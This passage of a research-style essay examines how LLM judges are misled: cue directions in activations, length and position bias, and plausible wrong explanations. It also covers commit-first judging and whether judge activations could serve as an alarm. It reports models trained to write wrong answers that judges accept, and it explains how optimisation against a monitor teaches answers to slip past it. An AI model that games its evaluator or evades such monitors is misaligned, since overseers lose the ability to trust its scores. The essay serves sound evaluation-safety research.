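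A control experiment helps with this problem. The researchers replaced each cue's direction at layer 31 with another cue's. This shifted scores by 0.51 to 1.38 points, compared with 1.13 to 3.43 for the cue's own direction. So each direction contains something specific to its cue and something shared with the others, which could be a general push towards a low score.

Blocking attention to the note alone, as in the test for cutoff depth, would give a clearer answer. If the score still dropped by the full amount with the note blocked from an early layer onward, the cue would have entered before that layer, and its effect would not depend on later layers attending to the note.

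### Predicting which scores will drop

The directions can also help predict which answers a judge will mark down. Xu, Li and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations pointed along them and trained a linear model to predict whether an edited answer would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, the model had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini, which read only the edited text.

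This comparison favours the activations, because the linear model learned from examples of lowered scores and GPT-4o-mini didn't. The three benchmarks had new questions but the same seven cues. Since reviewers' notes lower scores by 1.56 points and emotional tone lowers them by only 0.07, a model could do quite well just by recognising the cue. Comparing the linear model with a text classifier trained on the same examples would show how much the activations add.

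A more complex model relied most on layers 22 to 28, at relative depths of about 0.7 to 0.9. Vulnerability to these cues may therefore be easiest to detect in the later layers, but the study did not measure when each score settled. It also trained the models to predict when scores would be lowered, whereas someone trying to game a judge would want to raise them.

### Position heads and the length direction

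The interventions by Mukherjee and Sitaram weakened position and length bias in pairwise judges, but they don't show at what depth these biases act. The study doesn't report which layers contain the attention heads behind position bias. Switching those heads off removed only 33 to 54 percent of the bias, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

Removing the length direction changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, and the negative value suggests a slight preference for shorter answers. Again, they don't report where in the network the direction has its effect, which could be near the end, as with the actors' names in the GPT-2 film reviews.

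Removing length bias left agreement with human labels unchanged, so a judge can become harder to exploit without becoming more accurate. In *Breaking the Mirror*, steering stopped judges from wrongly favouring their own answers in up to 97 percent of cases, but it also made them unstable on cases where preferring their own answer was correct.

Mukherjee and Sitaram could test whether a judge's decision depth predicts how easily it is misled, since they measured causal decision depth and biases such as length and position bias in many of the same models. Length bias would suit this test better, because their patching method works worst on the pairs that are easiest to exploit through position.

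### Misleading a judge that reads the answer

Some changes to an answer mislead a judge only if the judge processes their content. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 judges wrong answers with and without a plausible explanation. The explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average, and deliberately persuasive wording worked no better than a plain justification. Judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10 percent when the added explanation offered no support.

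The empty version also changed the format, so most of the effect must come from the content. Skimming doesn't easily explain that. A judge that takes many layers to follow an explanation might be more susceptible to this kind of change than one that settles early, but the study didn't measure activations, so the link to depth is only a guess.

### Whether the judge can solve the task

Besides settling depth, a judge's competence is another possible predictor of how easily it is misled. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models to write solutions to school mathematics problems that the same models, acting as judges, would accept. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while only about 20 percent of the answers were correct. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring didn't help much, as it still accepted 71.9 percent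 of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers.

The protection has a limit that follows from how it works. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This can't happen more often than it gets the problem wrong:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

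This accuracy is measured on problems where the answer under review is wrong, and those problems may be harder than average. In Zhou's experiment, the limit was about 7 percent. The 71.9 percent is about ten times that, so the answer the judge had already seen must have influenced its supposedly independent working.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (September 2026) tested this defence on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions per run in batches of eight, starting each new batch from the two best solutions in the previous one. Half of a solution's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Two tasks were so easy that no gap appeared between the scores and the hidden-test results. The table shows both runs for each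 of the other two tasks.

| Task | Misleading solutions, ordinary judging | Misleading solutions, judge commits first | Judge solves the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 of 3 attempts |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 of 3 attempts |

Having the judge commit first removed the problem on one task but made it worse on the other, where the judge's own solution was wrong. In one run on that second task, the solutions passed two thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own, but their scores averaged 0.99.

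A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts. Under ordinary judging, it let through 4 misleading solutions, compared with 90 and 93 for the larger model. So a judge's competence may predict how easily it is misled even without the defence, though this comparison rests on one task and a single run of the smaller judge.

Three attempts are too few to measure competence well. If Opus 4.8's true solve rate on the interval task were one third, it would commit to a correct solution in both runs about one time in nine. Its true rate may be higher, or it may have been lucky. Protection depends on whether the particular answer the judge commits to is right, and a solve rate only estimates the chance of that. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

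A judge can be misled without skimming, as happened in the interval task. The solution was supposed to merge intervals that touch, but it also merged 1–2 with 3–4. The judge quoted the faulty condition, correctly described its effect and gave that as a reason for full marks. It had found the decisive detail but misunderstood the task, and a verdict like this could settle at any depth.

Committing first also applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked for a match, so it has no clear meaning for comparing two poems. Developers rarely use it even where it applies. Gozel examined 24 suitable judge configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none of them committed first.

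### Contested cases

Judges also change their verdicts under pressure more easily on cases where other judges disagree. *Jagged Judges* (2026) measured how stable nine judges' verdicts were under pressure. Stability had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with the size of the majority among the judges beforehand. Two checks on a single judge, repeating the question and reordering the arguments, had correlations of 0.42 and 0.37 with stability.

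*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) challenged judges after they had given a verdict. The judges reversed their verdicts 43 percent of the time on the 83 pairs where they had initially agreed with each other, and 75 percent of the time on the 17 pairs where they had not. Their stated confidence didn't help predict reversals because it was high for nearly every verdict. Challenging a verdict differs from editing an answer, but both results suggest that settling depth would be useful only if it improved on predictions made from a simple vote among judges.

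A fair comparison would therefore include the verdict margin, the judge's solve rate and the agreement of other judges alongside settling depth.

### Using depth as an alarm

If verdicts that settle early turned out to be easier to exploit, developers might want to send them to a human reviewer. Flagging verdicts from the judge's activations is appealing because Marioriyad and colleagues found that a judge's explanation rarely mentions the cue that changed its verdict.

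Easy comparisons would cause many false alarms. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, a cue misleads it into getting 100 of them wrong, and 80 of those 100 settle early. If 300 of the other 900 also settle early because the comparison is easy, 380 verdicts would be flagged, and the judge would have been misled in 21 percent of them. That is about twice the base rate of 10 percent and could be worth the reviewers' time.

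The alarm would do much worse if developers also used it to select answers. Suppose a training process rewards answers that the judge accepts and the alarm passes. At first, the alarm stops 80 of the 100 misleading answers, and the model learns to write more answers like the 20 that get through. After a few rounds, the judge may settle late on most of the misleading answers, and the alarm will miss them. This can happen even if the model has no access to the judge's activations, because the reward depends on which answers get through.

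Settling depth might be easy to shift in this way. Under the last-change rule, a verdict counts as late if the leading verdict reverses even once near the end. An answer with points both for and against it could keep the margin close to zero until then. A causal measure such as the cutoff depth would be harder to shift, because the later layers would have to use the answer. But an answer with a plausible wrong explanation could give them something to use.

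Optimisation has already produced misleading answers that don't depend on obvious surface cues. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter during training and were cleanly written but had faulty arithmetic, so an alarm for padding would have missed them. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree didn't solve the problem, since the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 44 to 55 percent. Training against their combined verdict didn't help either. A depth alarm would be even less independent than a second judge, because it relies on the same network that accepted the wrong answer.

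Settling depth would be more useful as an occasional check that plays no part in training. Zhou measured true accuracy this way, using correct answers withheld from both the judge and the training process. Developers could record settling depths on a sample of verdicts after training and compare them with human reviews. But if they then kept the training runs with the fewest alarms, they would again be selecting against the alarm, though more slowly.
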